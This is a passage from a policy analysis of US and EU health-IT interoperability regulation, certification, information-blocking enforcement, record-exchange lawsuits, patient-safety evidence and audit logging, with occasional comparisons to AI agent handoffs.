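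HL7 published FHIR Release 5 in 2023, but the regulation still specifies version 4.0.1, which dates from 2019. This stability suits a standard that thousands of hospitals have installed, but it would suit a young agent protocol less well. MCP went through four dated versions between November 2024 and November 2025, so even an annual list would have fallen well behind.

### The ban on information blocking

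A certificate shows that a product can share data, but a vendor could still charge a rival an excessive fee to connect, and a hospital could refuse to turn on the connection. The Cures Act therefore banned information blocking, which it defines as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. ONC's regulations allow exceptions for purposes such as protecting privacy and security.

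The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigates complaints of information blocking. OIG and ONC's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) explains that the penalties depend on who blocked the information.

| Who | What they can face |
|---|---|
| Developers of certified health IT, and others who offer it | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; developers can also lose a product's certificate or be banned from the programme |
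| Health information exchanges and networks, which pass records between providers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Hospitals, clinicians and certain groups of providers in Medicare programmes | Lower Medicare payments or similar disincentives |

Certification thus brings extra duties. A developer that seeks a certificate to sell to hospitals risks million-dollar fines for its business conduct. The ban generally doesn't cover developers without a certified product, unless they also run an exchange.

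These powers came into force slowly. The ban took practical effect in 2021, more than four years after Congress passed it. OIG could not penalise developers and exchanges until September 2023, and the disincentives for providers followed in July 2024. In September 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered more resources for enforcement, and the two offices issued their alert.

The law firm article *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman and Franco, 2026) told clients that enforcement of the information blocking rules was "officially here", and Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) called information blocking an operational risk rather than a theoretical one. The government had taken only modest action by then. Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, had said at its annual meeting that the office was sending out notices of investigation. Pitman and Franco acknowledged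 that there had been no enforcement since 2021, despite nearly 1,600 complaints.

Reynolds (2026) reported in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* that regulators had thousands of claims to deal with by October 2026. It is unclear whether any of the notices has led to a fine or a lost certificate. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC's October rule trimmed the certification programme and delayed decisions on information blocking.

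Behaviour may have improved anyway. In *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, Olsen (2026) reported in July that fewer exchanges now say they experience blocking, though ONC warned that some companies could still be doing it often. Fines are unlikely to explain the decline if nobody had paid one. Other possible explanations are fear of future penalties, better technology, or exchanges that have stopped complaining.

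Congress tried to make companies share data by banning information blocking and setting large fines, but five years after the ban took effect it had produced mostly complaints and investigations. The Medicare payment rules changed behaviour within a few years, probably because officials had less to prove. Checking whether a hospital reported using a certified product is routine paperwork, while an information blocking case requires investigators to establish what a company did and whether an exception covers it. A rule about agent handoffs would be similarly hard to enforce if it concerned how firms behave rather than what their software can do.

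### Europe's direct duties on record systems

The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, entered into force on 26 March 2025. It imposes duties on anyone who makes an electronic health record system for the EU market, whether or not the customer receives public money. A system that doesn't comply will be illegal to sell in the EU, whereas in the United States it would only be unattractive to hospitals that treat Medicare patients.

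Each system will have to contain two standard components. One lets it send and receive data in a common European format. The other logs who viewed a patient's data, which categories they saw, and when. The manufacturer must test both components in an official digital testing environment, put the results in its technical file, declare that the system conforms, and attach the CE mark. It must also enter the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can demand corrections or have a dangerous or non-compliant system taken off the market.

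Europe is more lenient in one respect, because manufacturers sign their own declarations of conformity, whereas in the United States an outside body decides whether a product passes certification. However, compliance is mandatory in Europe, while American developers choose whether to seek certification. The official European test environment limits how much manufacturers can overstate their products' compliance, and much will depend on how often the authorities check the declarations.

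The regulation leaves the details of the exchange format to the European Commission, which has to set them in further legal acts. That avoids fixing a version in the main law, since the Commission can amend those acts without reopening it. The timetable in the regulation as published runs to 2031:

- **26 March 2027:** the regulation starts to apply in general, and the Commission's main technical specifications are due.
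- **26 March 2029:** the duties cover systems that handle patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines. Most of the rules on reusing health data for research and policy also begin.
- **26 March 2031:** the duties extend to medical images, laboratory and other test results, and hospital discharge reports.

As of December 2026, Europe has no results to compare with the American ones. A manufacturer that sells only laboratory systems has more than four years before it must comply, and it does not yet have the final specifications.

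## Why did health data exchange stay fragmented under common standards?

By the mid-2010s federal money had put certified record systems into most American hospitals, and those systems had to produce patient summaries in a common format. Doctors still couldn't count on being able to use each other's records, because certified systems expressed the same facts in different ways and some companies made more money when records stayed where they were. National networks later connected many of the hospitals, but they could deliver a request for records without verifying the stated reason.

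### Certified documents that software misread

The common format was the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture (C-CDA), HL7's set of templates for documents such as discharge summaries. A C-CDA document can give the same information as text for people and as coded data for software. *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues, 2014) tested whether software could rely on the coded data. The researchers contacted 107 health IT organisations and collected 91 sample documents, all about fictional patients, from 21 products. Seventeen of those products had federal certification by the end of the study. The researchers checked seven kinds of content in one document from each product, generally the fullest, by hand and with automated tools.

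The 615 recorded problems, about 29 per product, include both errors that broke a mandatory rule of the standard and variations that the standard allowed. A mistake repeated for every drug on a list counted only once.

| Type of problem | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional details included by some products and omitted by others | 161 | Only one sample recorded how blood pressure was measured, such as with the patient seated |
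| Wrong or missing codes | 142 | The code for penicillin, labelled "codeine" |
| Data in the wrong place or badly organised | 110 | A vaccine listed among test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | A dose of "40 mg" in a field that should have said 1, for one tablet |
| The same fact expressed differently | 52 | "Every day" given in hours by one product and in days by another |
| Faulty links between coded data and text | 45 | A link to an allergic reaction, a cough, but not to its cause, aspirin |
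| Other | 8 | |

The penicillin entry shows how such an error could hurt someone. Code 7982 means penicillin in RxNorm, the standard drug vocabulary, but the entry's label and accompanying text were for codeine. If the entry recorded an allergy, a doctor reading the text would learn that the patient can't take codeine, while the hospital's prescribing software, which reads the code, would warn against penicillin but not codeine.

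Documents that followed every rule could also cause problems. Vendors had to give a code for each drug but could leave its dose, timing and route blank. A blank might mean that nobody knew the dose or that the product never filled in that field, and the receiving system had no way to distinguish the two or recover a missing dose. Telephone numbers also came in 12 different patterns, though software can clean those up fairly easily.

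Ten of the 21 products passed the official validator, a tool used in certification, without errors. That validator mainly checked whether documents had the right structure. A second tool, written by one of the researchers, checked things like whether the codes were valid. Products averaged 63% on it, and their scores did not correlate with their official results. Several vendors said they had concentrated on passing the official test.

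In the blog post *C-CDAs — What are they good for?*, Kreda and Mandel explained that software could not read all of a patient's data correctly and unambiguously from a randomly chosen certified document. They blamed incomplete guides, gaps in the certification tests and small mismatches between the standard and how the government used it. They still thought the documents were useful for work such as spotting trends across many patients, where ambiguity in a single record matters less.

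The sample was small and the vendors had volunteered, but the researchers expected more problems in real hospitals than in the test documents. D'Amore later led a test of more than 50 certified products on a newer version of the format. *Measuring the Promises of Interoperability*, his account in Chief Healthcare Executive, reports progress on many of the earlier problems.

*EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* describes a national survey in which fewer than a third of family doctors said they often received outside information automatically, across the types of data covered. Even doctors who routinely received it often found it hard to locate or use. The survey found no group of doctors with consistently good experiences for others to learn from, perhaps because each doctor depends on the systems of every other organisation that treats the same patients. *Success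 and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* notes that certification requires systems to capture certain data, but organisations still code and store those data in different ways.

### Who gains when records stay put

A vendor of health record systems can profit when its system connects poorly with others. If another company's system can't read a hospital's old records, switching is expensive for the hospital. The vendor can also charge for each interface, or make its own add-on products work better than a rival's. Suppose a heart clinic is choosing a record system, and only the vendor used by a large hospital nearby can deliver referrals and test results without extra fees. That vendor has an advantage even if its software is worse for heart specialists.

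Hospitals may gain too, because patients have a reason to stay with a hospital where their history is easy to find. Both vendors and hospitals can keep this advantage without violating a standard, by delaying a connection or leaving optional fields empty.

It is hard to measure how often companies block information on purpose, because a deliberate delay looks much like a technical problem from outside. *Successes and Barriers of Health Information Exchange Participation Across Hospitals*, which covers South Carolina from 2014 to 2020, found that nearly all hospitals took part in exchange but still faced technical and legal barriers, some specific to particular vendors. About 60% of hospitals answered the questions about barriers, and the survey didn't ask how much data they exchanged. The decline in information blocking that exchanges reported in 2026 is also uncertain evidence, because exchange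 staff can see that data did not arrive but usually not why.

Lawsuits have made more specific accusations against Epic, the largest American vendor of health record systems, which has 42% of the hospital market (Fierce Healthcare, *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*). The Texas attorney general has accused the company of monopolising the market and restricting parents' access to their children's data (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). The accusations show how a dominant vendor's interests could conflict with easy data exchange, but they don't establish that Epic acted on those interests.

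### Three ways to connect strangers

A hospital can't negotiate with every other hospital that one of its patients might visit, so networks offer common terms.

CommonWell is an alliance that several of Epic's rivals founded in 2013 to help their customers find patients' records in each other's systems. Carequality connects separate networks through shared legal and technical rules for answering each other's requests. It reaches more than 600,000 care providers, 50,000 clinics and 4,200 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare. Carequality says it supports the exchange of a billion clinical documents a month.

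ONC created the federal version, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), under the Cures Act. Approved networks sign a common contract and connect their own members. *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the VA and the military health system joined in November 2026 and that the network links more than 110,000 clinical sites.

TEFCA has grown fast, but not as fast as official figures suggest. In June 2026 the health department, HHS, announced that the number of records exchanged had risen from 10 million to more than 1 billion "in less than one year". But Fierce Healthcare's *500M records exchanged through TEFCA, federal health IT office boasts* (2026) reported in February that the total was nearly 500 million, up 4,900% since January 2025. That implies 10 million records in January 2025, so reaching a billion took about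 17 months. The second half-billion took four and a half months, or roughly 110 million records a month. If TEFCA's "records" are comparable to Carequality's "documents", TEFCA was carrying about a ninth of Carequality's volume.

### Particle Health and two accounts of "treatment"

Health data networks rely heavily on a short statement of why the requester wants a record. US privacy law lets a provider share records for treatment without the patient's written permission, so a company that wants them for another purpose has an incentive to say they are for treatment.

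Particle Health collects patients' records from many sources for digital health companies. In March 2024 Epic filed a formal dispute with Carequality, saying that Particle was passing records to companies that used them for purposes unrelated to treatment. In April Epic stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers. In late August Carequality found that two of the customers had taken records by falsely claiming they were for treatment, and it suspended both customers for 12 months. Particle agreed to a corrective plan and six months of extra oversight.

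Particle Health (2024) then sued Epic in federal court in New York. Particle had begun serving organisations that both insure and treat patients, which may use records for purposes such as processing claims. It said privacy law and the networks' rules allowed this. Particle alleges that Epic attacked it as a new competitor to protect Epic's payer platform, a product for insurers. Epic says it acted to protect patients' privacy.

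In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of Particle's nine claims against Epic. She let the three main monopolisation claims proceed, along with one alleging interference with Particle's contracts. She called Carequality's corrective plan "entirely reasonable" but found Epic's alleged conduct "sufficiently anticompetitive", as PYMNTS reported. At that stage a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so neither company has won. She limited the next round of evidence mainly to whether payer platforms are a separate market, and Particle's case could fail if they aren't.

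Epic denied the remaining claims. Particle's chief executive replied that Epic was using patient privacy as "a pretext", according to *Epic denies all claims in Particle Health antitrust lawsuit* in Becker's Hospital Review. In late December, Keeler (2025), who writes about health data exchange, called evidence gathering "deadlocked", though documents from the Texas investigation might break the deadlock if they become public.

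Carequality's findings support Epic's concern about false requests, but they don't show why Epic cut off the customers when it did. A company can have both a good privacy reason and a commercial reason for the same decision, which makes it awkward for a dominant vendor to police a network that its competitors need.

### Health Gorilla and the records that went to lawyers

In January 2026, Epic, three health systems and the health IT provider OCHIN filed a second lawsuit, against Health Gorilla, one of TEFCA's approved networks, and several of its clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs claim that the clients posed as healthcare providers to obtain nearly 300,000 patient records and marketed some of them to lawyers looking for people to join class actions.

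According to the complaint, one client, RavillaMed, took more than 17,000 records from Epic's users in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October but sent far fewer back, which the plaintiffs considered odd for a company treating patients. They also allege that the defendants used shell companies and fake provider numbers. MedCity News (2026) reports a further allegation that the defendants added "junk" information to records to make their activity look like care, which could mislead a real doctor.

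Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. It says it suspended the connections and began an investigation as soon as it learned of the allegations, and that Epic is using information Health Gorilla volunteered. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. MedCity News' *Health Gorilla Calls Epic Lawsuit ‘Attack on Interoperability’ in Motion to Dismiss* (2026) reports the company's argument that the networks' own procedures should settle the dispute. Keeler's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (2026) reports that RavillaMed and another defendant, LlamaLab, filed a separate motion to dismiss.

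In March one client, GuardDog Telehealth, agreed to a judgment admitting that its business had been to request records, summarise them and give them to law firms. It said it had thought this was allowed and had believed Health Gorilla knew. Days later the two companies issued a joint statement in which GuardDog's co-owner said the requests had been for treatment after all, and that the patients had authorised them. Health Gorilla said GuardDog had told it the same in 21 recorded meetings.

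One part of the plaintiffs' case has weakened. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that Epic was dropping its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken them. Epic has been seeking a jury trial of the wider case.

### Why a valid request can carry a false claim

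Suppose a company called Lakeside Chronic Care requests the records of a woman injured in a bus crash. The request has a valid signature, identifies the right patient and gives its purpose as "treatment". The hospital's system can check that the request came from Lakeside, that Lakeside belongs to the network, and that "treatment" is a permitted value, but it can't check from the message whether anyone at Lakeside is caring for her. Lakeside could therefore get her records and send them to a law firm without any system involved violating the technical standard.

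Another field would help only if the receiver could check it against something Lakeside doesn't control, such as a register of licensed clinicians or the woman's own confirmation. Even a licence number can belong to someone who has never met her. In the Health Gorilla case, the plaintiffs' suspicions came largely from information outside the individual messages. They compared how many records RavillaMed took and returned, and noticed that its website had stock photographs and little information about how it treated anyone.

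GuardDog's conflicting statements also suggest that the purpose of a request can be unclear. If a nurse summarises a patient's records and the patient's lawyer also gets the summary, honest people could disagree about whether the request was for treatment. A network therefore has to define the permitted purpose and check that each requester has it.

Hospitals leave much of the work of checking a requester to the network that admitted it. A network has a reason to take requesters' word when they are its customers, whatever the court decides about Health Gorilla. Agent handoffs can have the same weakness, since a signature shows which agent sent a message but not whether the person named in it approved the request.

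### What the remedies fixed and cost

Narrower guides and better examples reduced technical misreadings, and finding the ambiguities took little time. D'Amore and colleagues held ten one-hour group calls, with eight organisations on a typical call, and spent another 15.5 hours reviewing documents with individual vendors. If each organisation sent one person, vendors spent under 100 hours in meetings. Changing the products took longer, since many vendors said they would have to address the feedback in a later release.

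Shared testing gave vendors a way to find mistakes that the original certification test missed. ONC's *The C-CDA Scorecard Continues to Improve C-CDA Implementation across Health IT Settings* says that ONC's public tool gave feedback on more than 100,000 documents in a year, but that figure doesn't show how much the documents improved. The Sequoia Project, a non-profit that supports health data exchange, began testing the content of exchanged documents in February 2018. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* lists optional fields and inconsistent terminology among the reasons for this testing, the same problems that D'Amore's team had found four years earlier. Such tests also need someone to maintain current lists of drug and laboratory codes. In 2014 no authority hosted a reference set, so D'Amore's team used unofficial ones in its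 tool.

Common contracts let hospitals exchange records without negotiating separately, and they gave Carequality the power to suspend companies that lied. But Carequality took about five months to decide on Particle's customers, and the public saw only a redacted version of the decision, two months later. GuardDog has admitted that its predecessor was already giving medical records to law firms in 2022. The proposed penalty for GuardDog, a permanent ban from both TEFCA and Carequality, came from a lawsuit rather than the networks' own procedures.

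In June 2026 ONC awarded a contract for closer oversight of TEFCA and began extra reviews of its networks and their participants. It also said it would refer suspected fraud to agencies including the Department of Justice. The government now pays for some of the checking, and honest newcomers may face more questions before they can connect.

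## Did standards and certification make patients safer?

Electronic exchange of records probably spared some patients repeat tests, and hospital software got better at catching dangerous prescriptions as certified systems spread. There is little evidence that either change prevented injuries or deaths. The clearest fall in harm came from a programme that taught hospital doctors to brief each other in a set format, but it included so much training that nobody can say how much the format itself contributed.

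### What exchange did for patients

Researchers have measured the savings from shared medical records far more often than the injuries prevented. When a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a doctor who can open last week's blood tests from another hospital may not need to repeat them, which saves time and money. The outside record prevents an injury only if it changes a decision that would have harmed him, for example by showing a blood thinner he forgot to mention.

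*Outcomes From Health Information Exchange* (Hersh, Totten and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 34 studies, most of them American. The table shows how many found a benefit for each main outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|
| Fewer laboratory tests, emergency departments | 4 of 4 |
| Fewer laboratory tests, outpatient clinics | 1 of 2 |
| Fewer scans, emergency departments | 7 of 7 |
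| Fewer scans, outpatient clinics | 1 of 2 |
| Lower emergency department costs per patient | 2 of 2 |
| Fewer hospital admissions | 5 of 8 |
| Fewer readmissions | 1 of 2 |
| Fewer deaths or less illness | No studies |

Hersh and colleagues rated this evidence as low in strength, mainly because most of the studies were retrospective. Doctors choose when to look up outside data, so the patients they look up may differ from other patients. Two randomised trials avoided that problem, and neither found a benefit. One tested sending emergency department reports directly. In the other, exchanged data helped staff find patients who weren't taking their medicines as prescribed, but staff intervention didn't lead those patients to take them more reliably. None of the 34 studies was designed to look for harm from exchange, such as a doctor acting on an outdated medication list.

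*The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality* (Li, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), a later review that focused more directly on safety, found 12 studies, some about connections inside a single hospital. One of the most encouraging covered eight hospitals that linked their infusion pumps to patients' records, so that nurses no longer had to type in each drug and dose. The share of infusions with the correct patient identity rose from 35.5% to 81%. Staff-reported safety events fell from four a year to one, but these are too few events to prove much.

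The largest study of patients in that review followed 241,510 hospital stays or patients with diabetes as 17 hospitals switched to a record shared with outpatient clinics. Return visits to the emergency department stayed between 16% and 17%, and readmissions between 9% and 10%. These rates are only rough signs of harm, but they would probably have fallen if the shared record had prevented many serious mistakes after discharge.

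Li and colleagues concluded that interoperability had some good effects on safety but that their size was unknown. They rated seven of the 12 studies as having a low risk of bias, under a lenient rule that required at least half of a study's features to look sound. They still judged the evidence as a whole to have a high risk of bias, and suspected that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also cited Rahurkar and colleagues' review of 27 studies, which found that most observational studies reported benefits but that the better-designed ones gave no strong evidence that exchange had caused them.

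There may also be less harm for exchange to prevent than its supporters hoped. In one study that Li's team reviewed, 209 of 2,625 safety reports about health IT (8%) involved interoperability problems. These problems arose more often between systems inside one facility than between separate providers. But staff can report only the problems they notice, so a doctor who never learns that an outside record exists can't report that it was missing.

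Some newer research does look at deaths. *The Impact of Health Information Exchange on In-Hospital and Postdischarge Mortality* (Turbow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) studied older Americans with Alzheimer's disease who were readmitted to a different hospital within 30 days of discharge. These patients often can't give their own history, so a shared record should matter more for them than for most patients. *Patterns and predictors of clinician use of interoperability tools* links interoperability to lower mortality in elderly people with Alzheimer's. Such a link is weaker evidence than a trial, because hospitals that share records may also be better run or better staffed.

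### Dangerous orders that software let through

A hospital's record system can prevent injuries without any outside data by warning a doctor who is about to prescribe something harmful. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this worked. It used a test conducted by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety results.

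A hospital taking the test enters made-up patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its own live system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records whether the system warns about each order or blocks it. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes some harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital that reports too many warnings on those, so a system can't pass by flagging every order.

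The study covered 2,314 hospitals between 2009 and 2018. The table gives the average percentage of dangerous orders that their systems caught.

| Type of order | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9 | 65.6 |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and age | 29.6 | 46.1 |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9 | 98.4 |
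| Drug unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 20.4 | 33.2 |

After nine years and more than $30 billion in federal incentives, the average hospital's software still let through about a third of the dangerous orders. The study didn't compare certified systems with uncertified ones, so it can't show whether certification caused the improvement. The group of hospitals also grew from 157 in the first year to 1,812 in the last. All of them volunteered, and Classen and colleagues thought hospitals outside the study probably did worse.

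The test measures warnings, which may not match injuries because a doctor may ignore a warning or a pharmacist may catch the mistake later. An earlier study found four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in a hospital's score. At that rate, the national rise of nearly 12 points would mean about nine fewer injuries per 100 admissions, which is hard to believe. More likely, hospitals that score well also do other things to keep patients safe.

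The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation between hospitals. Every leading vendor had at least one customer with a perfect score, so products that lacked the necessary checks can't explain all the poor results.

Hospitals' own settings seem to matter more. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Medi-Span, a database of drug rules that hospitals install in their record systems to generate warnings. With every warning switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. The 358 hospitals using it between 2017 and 2019 averaged 61% to 69%, depending on the year. In 2018, the product by itself caught every potentially fatal order in the test, while hospitals using it caught 81% on average and some caught none.

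Hospitals had a reason to switch warnings off, since doctors who see too many start to ignore them all. A score of 94% with everything on doesn't show that anyone could work with the product that way. Some hospitals also found better protection than a warning. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can be given into a vein but not into the spine, so they removed the spinal option from the ordering screen. Hospitals averaged 95% on orders for the wrong route, while the product alone scored 50%.

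Two of the study's five authors work for Medi-Span's maker, which has an interest in showing that low scores come from its customers' choices. However, Co and colleagues also cite 2024 results from a group of 16 hospitals that shared the same record system and drug database but scored anywhere from 26% to 89%. An outside laboratory that certifies a product before it is installed can't detect such differences.

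### Design rules without much checking

Even a correct warning can fail if it appears in the wrong place or looks like a dozen others. ONC's 2014 certification criteria therefore called for user-centred design, in which developers build a product around its users and test it with them. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* explains that vendors had to run usability tests on eight functions, including electronic prescribing and allergy lists, and report the results.

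In 2015 Ratwani and colleagues examined how vendors had responded and found that their designs and their use of these principles still varied widely. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* cites an earlier analysis that found developers failing to adhere to the usability requirements. This research compared vendors' practices with what the rules required. It didn't measure patient harm, so it is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of danger to patients.

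Full compliance might not have made patients much safer either. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites an evaluation which found that certification was not designed to prevent patient harm. The required usability tests didn't have to include representative users or realistic clinical situations, and they ignored the changes hospitals make when they install a product. A vendor could pass by testing a prescribing screen on a few people doing simple tasks, even if a tired doctor on a busy ward would pick the wrong dose from the same screen.

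The certification bodies seem to have checked reports more for completeness than for quality. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* found the same weakness in a newer requirement that developers test certified products in real use. It examined the 2022 and 2023 results that the developers with the largest market share had published on sending patients' information between providers, and most didn't show whether the product worked with other systems.

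Customers and researchers couldn't easily fill the gap, because many leading vendors restricted the publication of screenshots, which they claimed as their intellectual property. A hospital that found a confusing prescribing screen might need the vendor's approval before showing it to anyone else.

ONC's public list of certified products records some failures. *Improving the Usability and Safety of Digital Health Systems* reports that 3.7% of the products in one analysis had a fault in a certified function that could have harmed patients. The true share may be higher, because the list includes only faults that somebody found and recorded.

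### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

Software can pass a certification test and still be unsafe to use. That problem was at issue in a federal case that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American vendors of record systems, agreed to settle for $155 million in 2017. The government accused the company of getting its certificate by deceiving the body that tested its software. The accusations described here come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, and no court ruled on them.

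To be certified, a product had to use standard drug codes so that another system could tell exactly which drug a patient was taking. The software was supposed to look up any code in a complete database. According to the government, eClinicalWorks knew which 16 codes the test required and typed them directly into the program. The tester would have seen a correct answer every time, even though the software couldn't do the lookup being tested.

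According to the complaint, the software also didn't accurately record users' actions in its audit log, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for drug interactions, and didn't meet the requirement that doctors be able to move their data to another vendor's system. The settlement covered a separate allegation that the company had paid customers kickbacks to promote its product. MedCity News (2017) put the kickbacks at $392,000 or more.

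The government used the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from anyone who causes false claims for federal payment. Doctors and hospitals, not eClinicalWorks, had received the incentive payments. The government argued that the vendor had caused false claims because its customers claimed the money for using software with an invalid certificate. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), told its clients to read the case as a sign of closer scrutiny of record software.

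eClinicalWorks and three of its founders were jointly responsible for paying almost all of the $155 million. A developer agreed to pay $50,000 and two project managers $15,000 each. Under a five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general, the company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and hire an outside organisation to review its software quality. Customers could get corrected versions of the software or have their data moved to a competitor, both free of charge.

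eClinicalWorks' chief executive, Girish Navani, said the settlement recognised "that we have addressed the issues raised", according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, the health IT expert Stanley Nachimson compared the case to that of Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

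Any test with a short, predictable list of questions is easy to cheat on in this way, because supplying the answers takes less work than building the function. The test's designers could have made cheating harder by drawing codes at random from the full vocabulary. Leapfrog does something similar by giving each hospital a slightly different set of orders, but hospitals enter their own results, so its test also depends on honest reporting.

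Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, brought the lawsuit. The False Claims Act allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf, and Delaney received about $30 million. Such a payment is a strong incentive to report a false certificate, but it is available only where federal money depends on the certificate. Because the case sought to recover that money, the government didn't need to prove that the software had injured anyone.

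### The handoff programme that reduced errors

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, and the next doctor may miss a warning that the first one forgot to mention. I-PASS is a programme for making these conversations more reliable. Its name is a reminder of what to cover. For a child with asthma, an evening handoff might go like this:

- **Illness severity:** she is stable but needs watching.
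- **Patient summary:** she came in this morning and has improved with treatment.
- **Action list:** examine her again at ten o'clock.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** if she needs more oxygen, call the intensive care team.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the night doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handoff programme in nine hospitals that train children's doctors. They compared the six months before the programme with the same six months of the following year, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors, and two doctors judged each one without knowing which period it came from.

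| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Preventable injuries fell by 30%, and handoffs took no longer than before. The study had no control group, so something else might have improved care over the same period. The rate of unpreventable injuries stayed steady, which is some reassurance because better handoffs shouldn't affect it. Medication errors made up about half of all errors before the programme, but their small drop could easily be due to chance. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though communication improved at all of them.

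A larger follow-up suggested that the programme could work elsewhere. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes its introduction in 32 hospitals, including on adult wards. Doctors in training reported 47% fewer patients harmed by bad handoffs, with major harms falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year. This evidence is weaker than the first study's because it comes from surveys of doctors who knew about the programme, with a response rate of 59%. Like the first study, the follow-up had no control group. Several authors also own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, though they designed the study before the company existed and separate statisticians analysed the data.

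Other results have been less encouraging. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that surgical staff were still using the format well at 18 months, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly.

*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial of a different handoff format in Vancouver. Nine ward teams got a 45-minute lesson and a pocket card, while nine carried on as usual. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients. Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients handed over by trained teams, against 4.1% for the other teams. Only 20 patients were affected in total, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

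I-PASS included much more than a new form. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback. Posters and a logo promoted the programme, and seven of the nine original hospitals built the written format into their electronic records. Because these parts were introduced together, the 2014 results can't show how much any one of them contributed. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to give some wards only the form and others the form with the training, and compare the number of injuries.

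## What happened to health IT's rules on audit logs and AI disclosure?

Certified health record systems in the United States must keep audit logs, which show who opened or changed a patient's data. Since January 2025, their makers have also had to tell users 31 facts about any AI prediction tool they offer. In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the log requirements from certification and end the AI disclosures. Its final rule of October 2026 keeps the log requirements but ends the disclosures on 28 December.

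### What a certified system must log

If a nurse opens a neighbour's chart out of curiosity, the system should log the nurse's user name, the patient, the date and time, which data the nurse opened, and that the nurse only viewed it. ONC's criteria require a log entry when someone adds, changes, deletes, looks up, prints or copies patient data, or changes a user's privileges. This list of actions comes from a standard by ASTM International, a private standards body. ONC incorporated the standard by reference, as it did FHIR.

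A certified product must have logging switched on by default. Only a limited set of users may switch it off, and the log must record it if they do. The product can't let anyone edit or delete past entries, and it must be able to detect whether somebody has altered them another way, such as directly in the database. A second criterion requires reports that the hospital can sort, for example by user or patient. A third applies a shorter version of the logging rules to products that don't need the full set.

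The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, separately requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data and to review those records regularly, but it leaves the details to the hospitals. If ONC had dropped its audit criteria, hospitals would still have needed logs, but no outside laboratory would have checked that the software could produce them.

### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR can represent a log entry as a resource called AuditEvent, which builds on an audit format that DICOM maintains. The nurse's look at a test result would appear roughly like this:

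```
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "type": { "code": "rest" },
  "action": "R",
  "recorded": "2026-11-14T02:13:07Z",
  "agent": [ { "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/88" }, "requestor": true } ],
  "source": { "observer": { "reference": "Device/4" } },
  "entity": [ { "what": { "reference": "Observation/142" } } ]
}
```

The code "rest" means the request came through the web interface, and "R" means the nurse read the data. In FHIR, an "agent" is anyone or anything that took part in the event, so the same field can hold a person, an organisation or a program.

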